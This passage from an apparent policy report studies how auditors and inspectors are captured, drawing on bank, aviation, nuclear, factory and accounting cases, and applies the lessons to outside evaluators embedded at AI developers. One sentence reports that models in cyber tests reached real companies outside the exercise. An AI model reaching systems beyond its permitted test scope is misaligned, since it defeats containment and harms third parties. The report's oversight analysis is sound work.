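Even this system failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The damage had grown for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection largely to reduce the cost to its owner. Replacing the residents more often wouldn't have changed that decision,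 because NRC officials above them made it.

### Bank examiners in New York

Bank supervision, the precedent Amodei chose, has a worse record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed teams of examiners at the largest banks. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to find out why the examiners had missed so much.

Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own managers. The New York Fed valued consensus, so worrying observations went through many rounds of internal review and came out weaker. One employee told Beim that they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. If that is typical, no practical term limit is short enough to prevent it. New examiners probably learned deference from their colleagues as much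 as from bankers.

The New York Fed responded by reorganising its teams and hiring more specialists. One of them, Carmen Segarra, joined the team at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in 2014. Segarra had concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to drop the finding. In another case, examiners privately doubted a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander but questioned Goldman about it only gently. Some thought afterwards that they might still have pushed too hard.

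The New York Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. Recordings by one examiner on one team can't show how common such deference was. But they came from a team that the New York Fed had reorganised after Beim's criticism, which suggests that the reforms hadn't yet changed its culture.

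After the broadcasts, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington began reviewing whether examiners' disagreements reached senior officials. It had already set up a central committee to coordinate supervision of the largest banks, which reduced the New York Fed's control over its own judgements.

The New York Fed's examiners had a public employer and took no fees from the banks, but they still deferred to them. Their home office reviewed their judgements, and in Segarra's case the reviewers pressed her to soften her finding. A home office can correct a captured inspector or silence a strict one, and readers of the final report can't tell which happened. Embedded AI evaluators could reduce this danger by keeping each inspector's original conclusion on file, along with who changed it and why.

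### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

In the United States, aircraft manufacturers' own employees do some of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises companies such as Boeing to run units that check whether a design meets safety rules. The people in these units act for the FAA, but their company employs them.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) concluded that having Boeing employees act for the FAA created inherent conflicts of interest. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.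 In several cases, employees acting for the FAA knew of a safety concern but didn't tell the agency. An international panel of aviation regulators had also found signs of undue pressure in 2019.

Independent staff at the FAA didn't always help. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables. As at Davis-Besse, senior officials were more lenient than the specialists below them.

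Delegation still has a serious defence. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in 2020 that the system was sound. Manufacturers employ many of the people who understand modern aircraft best, and the FAA couldn't easily hire enough of them. The same argument could be made for letting an AI developer's own safety staff certify its models, where the pool of experts is even smaller.

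Congress kept the system but passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, gives them FAA advisers to talk to, and penalises companies that interfere with their work. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit was better protected, but that managers could still retaliate against inspectors through decisions about pay and layoffs.

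### Which safeguard works against which pressure

All three systems put inspectors close to the work, but a measure that helped in one often left the main weakness of another untouched.

| Safeguard | What it weakens | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on years at one site | Friendships; treating old flaws as normal | Deference that the inspector learns from their own agency |
| Home office that reviews judgements | Personal loyalty; reliance on the company's explanations | Leniency in the home office |
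| Outside employment and pay | Fear for salary or promotion | Hope of a later job with the company; need for access |
| Direct line to a public authority | Fear of losing access or of being overruled | Problems the inspector never notices; a timid authority |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a well-paid job soon after leaving | Jobs with the company's clients or rivals; employers willing to wait |

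The evaluators at OpenAI have home offices outside the company and are paid from outside it, but no public authority backs them. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete, unredacted findings. That is better than taking disputes to the managers whose work is under review, but the committee is part of the organisation being inspected.

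Both companies let evaluators disclose some of the limits they face. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its limitations as essential to the deal. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report that. Readers would then know that something was missing but not how much it mattered. A public body that read the unredacted report could tell them whether the published conclusions still held.

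The first pilots are too short for close friendships to form, so a term limit would add little. Renewal is a bigger concern. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but the details of that access remain open. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the next assessment. No fee is involved, but the incentive resembles that of Tarn, the invented audit firm that hoped to work for Marlow again. Agreeing on access for the second assessment before the first began would have removed much of this incentive.

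Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and the public record doesn't settle it. An employee deciding whether to mention a problem to Apollo is still likely to remember the case, especially since OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may approach. Two measures would help: private interviews, which METR has asked for, and legal protection for staff who speak to an authorised evaluator.

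### How much do cooling-off periods help?

Job offers are a particular risk for an embedded evaluator because the developer's managers can watch her work every day. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols.

The evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a future job makes inspectors lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the American securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively. This may be because a tough record shows the skill that law firms want in a lawyer, while firms seeking patents benefit more from a lenient examiner.

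A one-year wait removes only part of the temptation. Suppose Marlow's job pays $400,000 a year more than the evaluator's present one and she expects to stay in the industry for five years. Taking the job would earn her an extra $2 million without a cooling-off period and $1.6 million with one. The wait may reduce the temptation more by making the job less certain, because by the time Marlow can hire her, the managers she pleased may have left and her knowledge of its systems will be less current.

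Cooling-off rules also have to cover companies other than the one inspected. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, who then obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague. The documents concerned a bank that Bansal had once supervised and Goldman was now advising. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's regulator and later $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve also had a one-year ban for its most senior examiners, which it extended to more of its staff from 2017. A ban on joining Marlow wouldn't stop an evaluator from taking Marlow's secrets to a competitor, so an AI rule should also cover rival developers, at least for work that would use what she learned.

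Wide bans make recruitment harder. Specialists may decline to become evaluators if they can't work for any frontier developer for a year after leaving the role, and those who accept may be people the developers didn't want. Evaluators could pay part of a departing inspector's salary during the ban, and keeping the public's trust in their reports would be worth the expense. The money would have to come from donors or a levy, since an inspector whose severance depends on the developer has one more reason to stay on good terms with it.

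## Does retraining auditors change what they find?

Auditors with more training in audit skills report slightly more violations, although nobody has shown that the training is the cause. Ethics training can make officials more honest, but in the most relevant trial its effect on their daily work mostly disappeared within three months. Neither result comes from studying people who audit AI safety.

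The safeguards for embedded inspectors protect their willingness to report violations but don't help them recognise violations. Retraining in skill is meant to help auditors find more, while retraining in conduct is meant to make them report what they find. The kind an auditor needs depends on whether violations are being missed or going unreported.

In the earlier invented example, a new auditor found 40 per cent of violations and reported 95 per cent of those, so 38 per cent reached the report. Perfect honesty would raise that share to only 40 per cent, but enough skill to find 50 per cent of violations would raise it to 47.5 per cent. After eight years, the same auditor found 75 per cent of violations and reported 40 per cent of those, so 30 per cent reached the report. Enough added skill to find 85 per cent would then raise that share to 34 per cent, while enough added honesty to report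 50 per cent of what the auditor found would raise it to 37.5 per cent.

### Training and violations in factory audits

Many large brands pay inspectors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large audit company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. About 70 per cent were in China. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

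Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so a permanently bad factory couldn't distort the results. They also controlled for the year, the size of the team and the number of earlier audits, because factories tended to have fewer violations with each audit.

The audit company ran its own courses on skills such as interpreting labour law and spotting faked payroll records. For each team, the researchers counted the courses that its most highly trained member had taken. Each extra course was associated with about 2 per cent more reported violations. That is 0.14 violations per course, or about one for every seven courses. Teams with a member who had a graduate degree didn't report significantly more violations.

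The table puts this next to the study's other main findings.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| One more audit-skills course | +0.14 |
| Most experienced member has six years at the company instead of two | about +0.6 |
| A team member has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | +0.43 |
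| Factory or its agent pays instead of the brand | −0.6 |

Who paid for the audit made as much difference as four training courses. A regulator that retrained auditors but still let developers pay them could easily lose more from that arrangement than it gained from the retraining.

The figures for experience and repeat visits suggest rotating experienced auditors between clients rather than replacing them with beginners. Returning auditors recorded 4 per cent fewer violations. That is a much weaker warning against repeat visits than the evidence from medical device plants, where recalls were 57 per cent more likely after the same investigator's third visit. Auditors with more experience at their company recorded more violations, though the gain levelled off after about six years.

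The researchers couldn't establish why all-male teams reported less. Auditors they interviewed said that most factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to other women. That could matter when an AI auditor interviews staff, but it isn't obviously relevant to testing a model.

### Why the factory study doesn't prove that training works

The audit company didn't assign training at random. Lead auditors had taken 5.5 courses on average, compared with 2.6 for their colleagues. Auditors who take more courses may be more diligent to begin with, and would then have found more violations even without the training.

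Short and colleagues checked whether the company sent its best-trained auditors to the worst factories. Its managers said they assigned auditors based on language, availability and the need for a lead auditor, and the researchers found no reason in the data to doubt this. But they say they can't rule out other explanations, and they call for randomised experiments.

Some of the results are also fragile. The estimate for training fell by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out either audits by a single person or each factory's first audit. The estimate for returning auditors weakened similarly in both cases. Both estimates kept the same direction, so the effects may well be real, but they are small and uncertain.

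Nobody rechecked these factories as the engineers did in Gujarat, so the violation counts also can't show whether a well-trained team found more, concealed less or became fussier. A trial with AI auditors could avoid this problem by giving them copies of a model with known flaws, then recording which flaws each auditor found and which of those it reported.

### Does ethics training change what officials do?

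*Civil service reform and anti-corruption*, from the corruption research programme GI-ACE, describes a survey of 23,000 civil servants in ten countries in which ethics training was not associated with less corruption. But governments may send their most corrupt departments on the most courses, which would hide any benefit in a survey, though not in a randomised trial.

The most informative study took place among traffic police in Ghana's capital region. In *Proud to Belong* (2025), Harris, Borcan and colleagues randomly chose 21 of 32 police districts for a two-day course, and about half of the officers in those districts attended. Those who attended discussed why they had joined the police, practised dealing with drivers and took on a shared identity as "Agents of Change". The trainer sent them reminders for six months, and the police later held an award ceremony for them.

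Twenty months after the course, the researchers telephoned 412 officers from the 32 districts and asked each to toss a coin four times in private. Officers earned 10 cedis, a little less than an hour's pay, for each tail they reported. Honest officers would report three or four tails about 31 per cent of the time, but officers in the untrained districts did so nearly twice as often. Trained officers were about 17 percentage points less likely than untrained officers to report three or four tails.

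That comparison relies on duty rosters having determined, more or less by chance, who could attend. A more cautious comparison includes everyone in the chosen districts, whether they attended or not, and gives a difference of about 11 points. That difference isn't statistically significant after adjusting for officers' backgrounds.

The effect on police work was larger but brief. In the 17 districts with usable records, each officer had been filing about 0.18 traffic cases a month. In the chosen districts, that figure rose by 0.26 relative to the other districts in the three months after the course, then the increase faded. Officers may have worked harder, taken fewer bribes, or both. Filings rose again briefly after the award ceremony, which suggests that reminders help.

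Harris and colleagues found no robust effect on officers' reporting of misconduct. This result matters more for auditors than the coin game result, because reporting is their job. Junior officers in the chosen districts were also about 12 percentage points less likely to be promoted than those elsewhere. The researchers suspect, but can't confirm, that superiors resisted the new behaviour.

Other trials are less directly relevant or less complete:

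- Meyer-Sahling, Mikkelsen and Schuster (2022), in *Civil Service Reform and Anti-Corruption*, gave police in Bangladesh a one-day ethics course. Their preliminary results suggest that officers became more willing to decline gifts, but they didn't give the size of the effect.
- Canales (2025), in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, tested training with 1,854 police officers in Mexico City and found improvements in their attitudes and behaviour in the field. The course taught them to treat citizens fairly and didn't focus on bribery.
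- Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *Improving police performance in Rajasthan, India*, tried several reforms across 162 police stations. Only training and visits by officers posing as citizens had robust effects, and rotating officers' duties did not.

The Bangladesh project also shows why a trial needs a comparison group. Only 39 per cent of officers gave the same answer in June and December 2021 when asked about excuses for unethical behaviour. When answers are this unstable, surveys taken before and after a course could show an improvement that the course didn't cause.

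Longer-lasting effects appear in American finance, where a 2010 change to the qualifying exam for investment advisers replaced some questions on rules and ethics with technical ones. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct, and were more likely to leave employers hit by scandal. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and it concerns people entering a profession, who may be easier to influence than auditors with years of habits.

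Ethics training also varies widely. A review cited by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, found 41 theoretical approaches among 95 business ethics programmes, so one course's success is weak evidence that another will work.

### Can education tip a profession towards honesty?

Lee and colleagues suggested that education could make corrupt enforcers reform more often, which in their model can move a whole population to honesty. The Ghana trial supports the idea that education can reform enforcers, since a short course made some officers more honest in the coin game. It gives much less support to the idea that such reform can make a whole population honest.

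Honesty spreads through a profession when people copy their honest colleagues, but this may happen only once enough people have changed. In Ghana, untrained officers in the districts chosen for training behaved on average like officers elsewhere, though an exploratory analysis found that they cheated less where more of their colleagues had taken the course. Similarly, in an experiment with Ukrainian law students, which Harris and colleagues cite, integrity training reduced the students' willingness to arrange bribes in a game only if the researchers told them that most of their peers had taken it too.

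Training everyone at once is easier in AI auditing than in most professions, because specialised evaluation organisations probably employ only a few hundred people. Those employees could all take the same course within a month and know that the others had done so.

But the incentives auditors face continue after the course ends. If a yearly course improves their conduct for three months, the old pressures prevail for the other nine. If an auditor acts honestly and then loses a client, like a junior officer in Ghana who misses a promotion, colleagues have a reason not to follow that example. Conduct training is therefore a poor substitute for a system that pays auditors for accuracy, but it's worth adding to one.

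### How quickly do an AI auditor's skills go out of date?

Some AI auditing skills go out of date within months, whereas a factory inspector who learns to spot a blocked fire exit can use that skill for years. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, appeared in January 2025, when leading models answered fewer than 10 per cent of them correctly. On 2 February, OpenAI reported a score of 26.6 per cent for its deep research agent, which could search the web and run code. An auditor trained only to test models without such tools would have underestimated what OpenAI could already build.

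Testing methods changed again in 2026. In Irregular's cyber tests, models reached real companies outside the exercise, so testers needed to know how to contain a model as well as how to score it. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the investigators had to check whether the records were genuine and supervise AI agents that read transcripts for them. Training in how to question a single chatbot wouldn't have prepared them for either task.

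Suppose that a tenth of what auditors know about current testing methods goes out of date each month. With one course a year, an auditor's knowledge is 57 per cent current on average and 28 per cent current just before the next course. With a course every three months, the average is 86 per cent. Quarterly training takes about one and a half times as much teaching, because the four courses each replace 27 per cent of an auditor's knowledge, or about 108 per cent a year, while the annual course replaces 72 per cent.

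The monthly rate is invented, and skills such as interviewing staff and sampling records last far longer. A short technical update every three months would be a sensible starting point, with extra training before an auditor examines an unfamiliar kind of system. Auditors could also discuss recent conflicts of interest in these sessions, since the effects in Ghana faded over a similar period.

### When the developer teaches the course

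Developers know their newest systems best, so they are an obvious choice to train auditors on them. Suppose Marlow, the invented developer, offers its auditor Tarn a free three-day course on monitoring AI agents. Marlow's engineers teach Tarn's testers how the monitoring software works and which attacks it stops. They also mention that it is normal in the industry for such software to miss a tenth of what agents do.

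The retraining was meant to make Tarn's testers less dependent on Marlow, but it can lead to capture because they learn Marlow's view of what counts as safe along with useful skills. When they next find a monitor that misses a tenth of agents' actions, they may not record it as a weakness.

Marlow also chooses what to leave out of the course, and it has far more reason to teach auditors about flaws it has already fixed than about those it hasn't. If every audit firm takes the same course, rotation and back-checks lose much of their value, because the next auditor and the second team will overlook the same things.

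The factory study offers only indirect evidence on this risk. Short and colleagues found no link between the number of violations and whether auditors had taken courses run by the brands. But the brands were customers of the inspected factories, so they had less reason to teach leniency than the factories themselves would have had.

Developers should still explain how their systems work, because an auditor who doesn't know where the logs are can't check them. Someone else should teach auditors how to judge how serious a failure is and how to look for failures the developer hasn't mentioned. If a developer's engineers do teach, the organiser could keep their slides on file and invite a rival developer or an outside critic to cover the same subject.

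### Who else could train auditors?

Three kinds of organisation could run the courses, and each has a different weakness.

| Provider | What it could teach well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public institute | Current testing methods, using cases from its own work on unreleased models | Political pressure; secrecy agreements with developers |
| University | Statistics, experimental design and the limits of a test | Little access to frontier systems; slow to change courses; possible research funding from developers |
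| Professional body | Conflicts of interest, record-keeping and how past audits failed | Members pay its fees and may prefer easy courses |

A public institute is the best choice to lead the technical training. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models itself before release, so it depends less on developers' descriptions of them. It would need permission to turn confidential findings into exercises, perhaps by planting a similar flaw in an openly available model.

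If the same institute also back-checked audits, however, it might miss whatever its own course had taught auditors to ignore. A university could reduce that danger by designing some of the exercises and measuring whether the training works. To measure this cheaply, it could randomly choose which auditors take each course first, then have both groups audit the same flawed model before the second group starts.

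## Does re-certification remove bad auditors?

Re-certification removes bad auditors only if the test detects them. Failing it can remove an auditor or narrow what she may inspect, whereas retraining leaves every auditor in the job. But a lenient auditor may know her subject well and keep tidy files, so she could pass a test of knowledge and record-keeping. Catching her requires someone to re-examine her past audits. European regulators did part of this after a breast-implant scandal, and American inspectors do it every year in financial audit. The schemes for AI auditors hardly do it yet.

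### What the test has to detect

Suppose 20 out of 100 auditors are lenient. All the auditors take a test every few years, and those who fail have to leave. Each time, half of the lenient auditors and 5 per cent of the others fail.

| Stage | Lenient auditors | Other auditors | Lenient share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After the first test | 10 | 76 | 11.6% |
| After the second | 5 | 72.2 | 6.5% |
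| After the third | 2.5 | 68.6 | 3.5% |

The first test removes ten lenient auditors and four who aren't lenient. The third removes fewer lenient auditors (2.5 on average) than non-lenient ones (3.6), because few lenient ones are left. By then the profession has lost 29 of its 100 members, which would hurt a field as small as AI auditing.

Suppose 20 of 100 auditors are lenient. A test of knowledge alone might fail 5 per cent of the lenient auditors and 5 per cent of the others. Three rounds would remove about 14 auditors, and 20 per cent of those remaining would still be lenient. Gujarat's regulator recertified its pollution audit teams every two years, but false reports were still common.

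To fail half of the lenient auditors, re-certification has to examine their past work. Suppose a lenient auditor softens one report in five. If examiners repeat three of her audits and always recognise a softened report, they will catch her 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). Repeating ten audits would raise that to 89 per cent. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most basic frontier AI audit costs $300,000 or more, so ten full repeats would cost at least $3 million. Examiners could probably afford to repeat only a few tests from each audit.

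Reading old files is cheaper, but it can't expose a problem that a captured auditor never looked for. Only a fresh test can.

The table also leaves out the possibility that strict auditors become lenient. Suppose 10 per cent of them do so between tests, and that newcomers, a fifth of them lenient, replace everyone who fails. The lenient share eventually cycles between about 15 per cent just after each test and 23 per cent just before the next. Testing twice as often, with half as much drift between tests, lowers those figures to about 9 and 14 per cent. Even with a good test, the lenient share can therefore grow if testing is too infrequent.

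### How a breast-implant maker passed its audits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). Under European law, a certifier called a notified body must assess makers of riskier medical devices before those devices go on sale. PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German company.

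TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It didn't order tests of the implants or inspect the business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying. The EU's Court of Justice set out these facts in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The fraud came to light in 2010, after an unusually high number of implants had ruptured.

PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and the case doesn't show that the certifier was lenient in return for anything. But a knowledge exam would not have exposed the weakness in TÜV Rheinland's audits, and a check on whether it had followed the rules might have missed it too. The Court held that EU law at the time didn't generally oblige certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. French courts disagreed for years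 about TÜV Rheinland's liability, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found it negligent.

Someone who wanted to test TÜV Rheinland's judgement could have bought a few implants and analysed the gel. The equivalent in AI would be to test the model a developer runs, not only the copy it supplied for the audit.

### Re-assessing Europe's certifiers

Each European country designated and supervised its own certifiers, some much more carefully than others. In February 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed on a plan to tighten designation and supervision. By the end of that year, nearly all the countries with certifiers for high-risk devices had re-assessed those certifiers and confirmed their designations. At least eight countries demanded corrections or narrowed what a certifier could assess, and one certifier asked to give up its designation.

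From early 2013, experts from other countries and the Commission joined the national authorities on these assessments. By May 2014, the joint teams had assessed certifiers in 22 of the 23 countries that had any. According to the European Commission, every assessment found between 5 and 20 failures to meet the requirements, and in about half of the countries at least one was major. In serious cases, the national authorities suspended certifiers or narrowed their designations, and sometimes required a review of every certificate those certifiers had issued. One certifier lost its designation.

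Several others stopped work during 2013 before anyone had announced a joint assessment of them. The Commission doesn't explain why, but some may have left because they expected to fail, which would mean that a tough test can remove auditors even if they never take it.

These figures stop in 2014, and later totals are a poor guide to how many bad certifiers the reform removed, because certifiers also merge, leave the market for commercial reasons or decide not to apply under new rules. At the end of 2024, 51 certifiers, including TÜV Rheinland, held designations under the regulations that replaced the old system.

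The joint teams checked the certifiers' past work as well as their competence. They often found too little evidence that staff were qualified, and they also found shallow reviews of manufacturers' clinical evidence and poor sampling of technical files. But nothing in the Commission's account suggests that the teams retested any products, so they could have missed another fraud like PIP's.

Certifiers were also slow to adopt the most obvious remedy, unannounced visits to manufacturers. Of the 22 certifiers that joint teams assessed in the year to February 2014, only five had ever made one. Fourteen of the others had given themselves the right to do so, usually in their contracts, but had never used it. A certifier that makes such visits may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September 2013 the Commission recommended that all certifiers make random unannounced visits, check that purchases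 of raw materials match the number of finished products, and rotate their auditors. By April 2014, most of the certifiers at an industry meeting had started trials or real visits.

Joint assessment became compulsory in late 2013. Voluntary assessments continued until November 2014, and the European Commission counts 25 of them in 23 countries. One of the first five compulsory assessments led to the rejection of a new applicant. The EU's device authorities set out the later procedure in MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022), which includes a complete re-assessment three years after designation and every fourth year after that.

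When the new regulations took effect, so few certifiers had met the stricter entry requirements that manufacturers faced bottlenecks, the European Commission acknowledges in its proposal to revise the regulations. The EU has extended the transition periods several times, partly to avoid device shortages, according to the Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025).

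AI has far fewer auditors to lose. If five strict firms each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing the test in each round, the chance of losing at least one of them over three rounds would be 54 per cent. Limiting what a firm may audit would do less damage than removing its permission entirely. For example, a firm that had missed problems in a developer's internal monitoring could keep testing finished models while it retrained its staff.

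### What inspections did for American financial audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit public companies. Its inspectors review the files of completed audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 public clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. It can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke registrations.

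Research on these inspections is fairly favourable. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 reforms. The firms that left were worse than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more willing to warn that a company might fail. The reforms changed many things at once, so inspections may not explain all of these effects. But the exits resemble what happened in Europe, where some certifiers stopped before anyone tested them.

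Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them with those whose governments refused. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings about failing clients and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. None of these studies shows how much of the improvement came from removing bad auditors and how much from frightening the rest into doing better work.

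The PCAOB also gives firms a chance to improve by keeping its criticisms of their quality control private for 12 months. It publishes them only if the firm hasn't dealt with them by then. In September 2026, it published such criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The threat of publication gives firms a strong reason to fix their procedures, but the delay leaves clients uninformed for a year.

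Deficiencies have remained common. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that 39 per cent of the audits inspected in 2024 lacked enough evidence, down from 46 per cent the year before. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones. A deficiency means only that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the client's accounts were right.

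### How KPMG got the inspection list

In 2013, inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined. To improve its results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm. Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams* reports that Sweet allegedly copied the PCAOB's inspection plans to his own computer before he left.

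More leaks came from PCAOB employees who wanted jobs at KPMG, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). KPMG staff learned which audits would be inspected and altered the records of those finished audits. The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner who had received a tip reported it internally. KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator that oversees the PCAOB. The SEC barred several of the people involved, including Cynthia Holder, from practising before it (Brasseur 2019).

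An inspection is almost worthless if the list of files to be inspected leaks to the audit firm. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients and did poor work for 400 of them. Inspectors who open 50 files at random should find about 20 poor audits. If the firm sees the list first and repairs those 20, the inspectors find none, even though the other 380 poor audits remain.

Job offers tempted the supervisor's own staff here, just as they can tempt auditors. A cooling-off period would have kept Sweet out of KPMG for a while, but it would have done less about employees still at the PCAOB who hoped to join KPMG later. A supervisor of AI auditors could wait until the last minute to choose which audits to inspect, and tell only the inspectors who needed to know. Depositing working papers, as proposed earlier, would also stop firms from improving them afterwards.

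The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) also describes cheating on internal training exams, some of which the SEC had required after earlier misconduct. KPMG staff shared answers, and some changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, at times passing with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. The SEC also found that in October 2018 a partner texted images of the questions and answers to a required exam to another partner who had asked for them.

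KPMG's Dutch firm paid $25 million because its staff had shared exam answers for five years, according to Compliance Week's *KPMG Netherlands fined record $25M by PCAOB for exam cheating*. The firm had also misinformed the PCAOB about what it knew. A firm that examines its own auditors has an incentive to pass them, so an outside body should set and supervise the exams.

### Has the American supervisor become lenient?

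Flook (2026) reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* that deficiency rates at the four largest audit firms fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. The auditors may have improved, but the inspectors, or the people above them, may also have become more lenient.

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, suspects that regulators have been lenient. He notes that Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37 to 28 to 5 per cent, and puts the odds that random variation explains the latest drop at 1 in 6,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before the public sees them, first with the board and then with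 the SEC. The 2026 reports on the four firms were dated over a span of nine weeks, while the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks successful challenges could explain the spread.

Kramer admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret. There is also evidence against it. Before the new chair took office, preliminary findings had already pointed to an improvement in 2025. Inspectors also still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms in size, so they hadn't stopped looking. But that doesn't address Kramer's narrower suspicion that the largest firms have political influence the others lack.

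The new chair, Jim Logothetis, spent four decades at Ernst & Young, according to Dnews' *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens* (2026). His experience could make him better at spotting poor work. But Ernst & Young's rate fell the most, and Kramer says the PCAOB hasn't confirmed whether Logothetis stayed out of decisions about his old firm.

The PCAOB has also been shrinking. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than in 2025, and it plans to cut its staff from 864 to 817 (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*). The board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August 2026 it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

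The focus of inspections is also changing. According to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality-control systems. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own body, supports a stronger focus on those systems in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. This is reasonable, because inspectors open only a small sample of files, while a better system can improve every audit a firm does. But a firm with excellent procedures for reviewing evidence can still accept a weak explanation from a valued client, and inspectors who open fewer files will see fewer of those decisions.

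In November 2026 the PCAOB warned 97 firms that they would lose their registrations, according to its *All Updates and News Releases* (2026). CPA Practice Advisor (2026) called this the PCAOB's largest mass revocation ever. The notices were for delinquency, under a procedure for firms that stop filing reports and paying fees, and had little to do with lenient auditing. Removing inactive firms is worthwhile, but a count of revoked registrations is almost useless as a measure of how many bad auditors a supervisor has caught.

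### What exists for AI auditors

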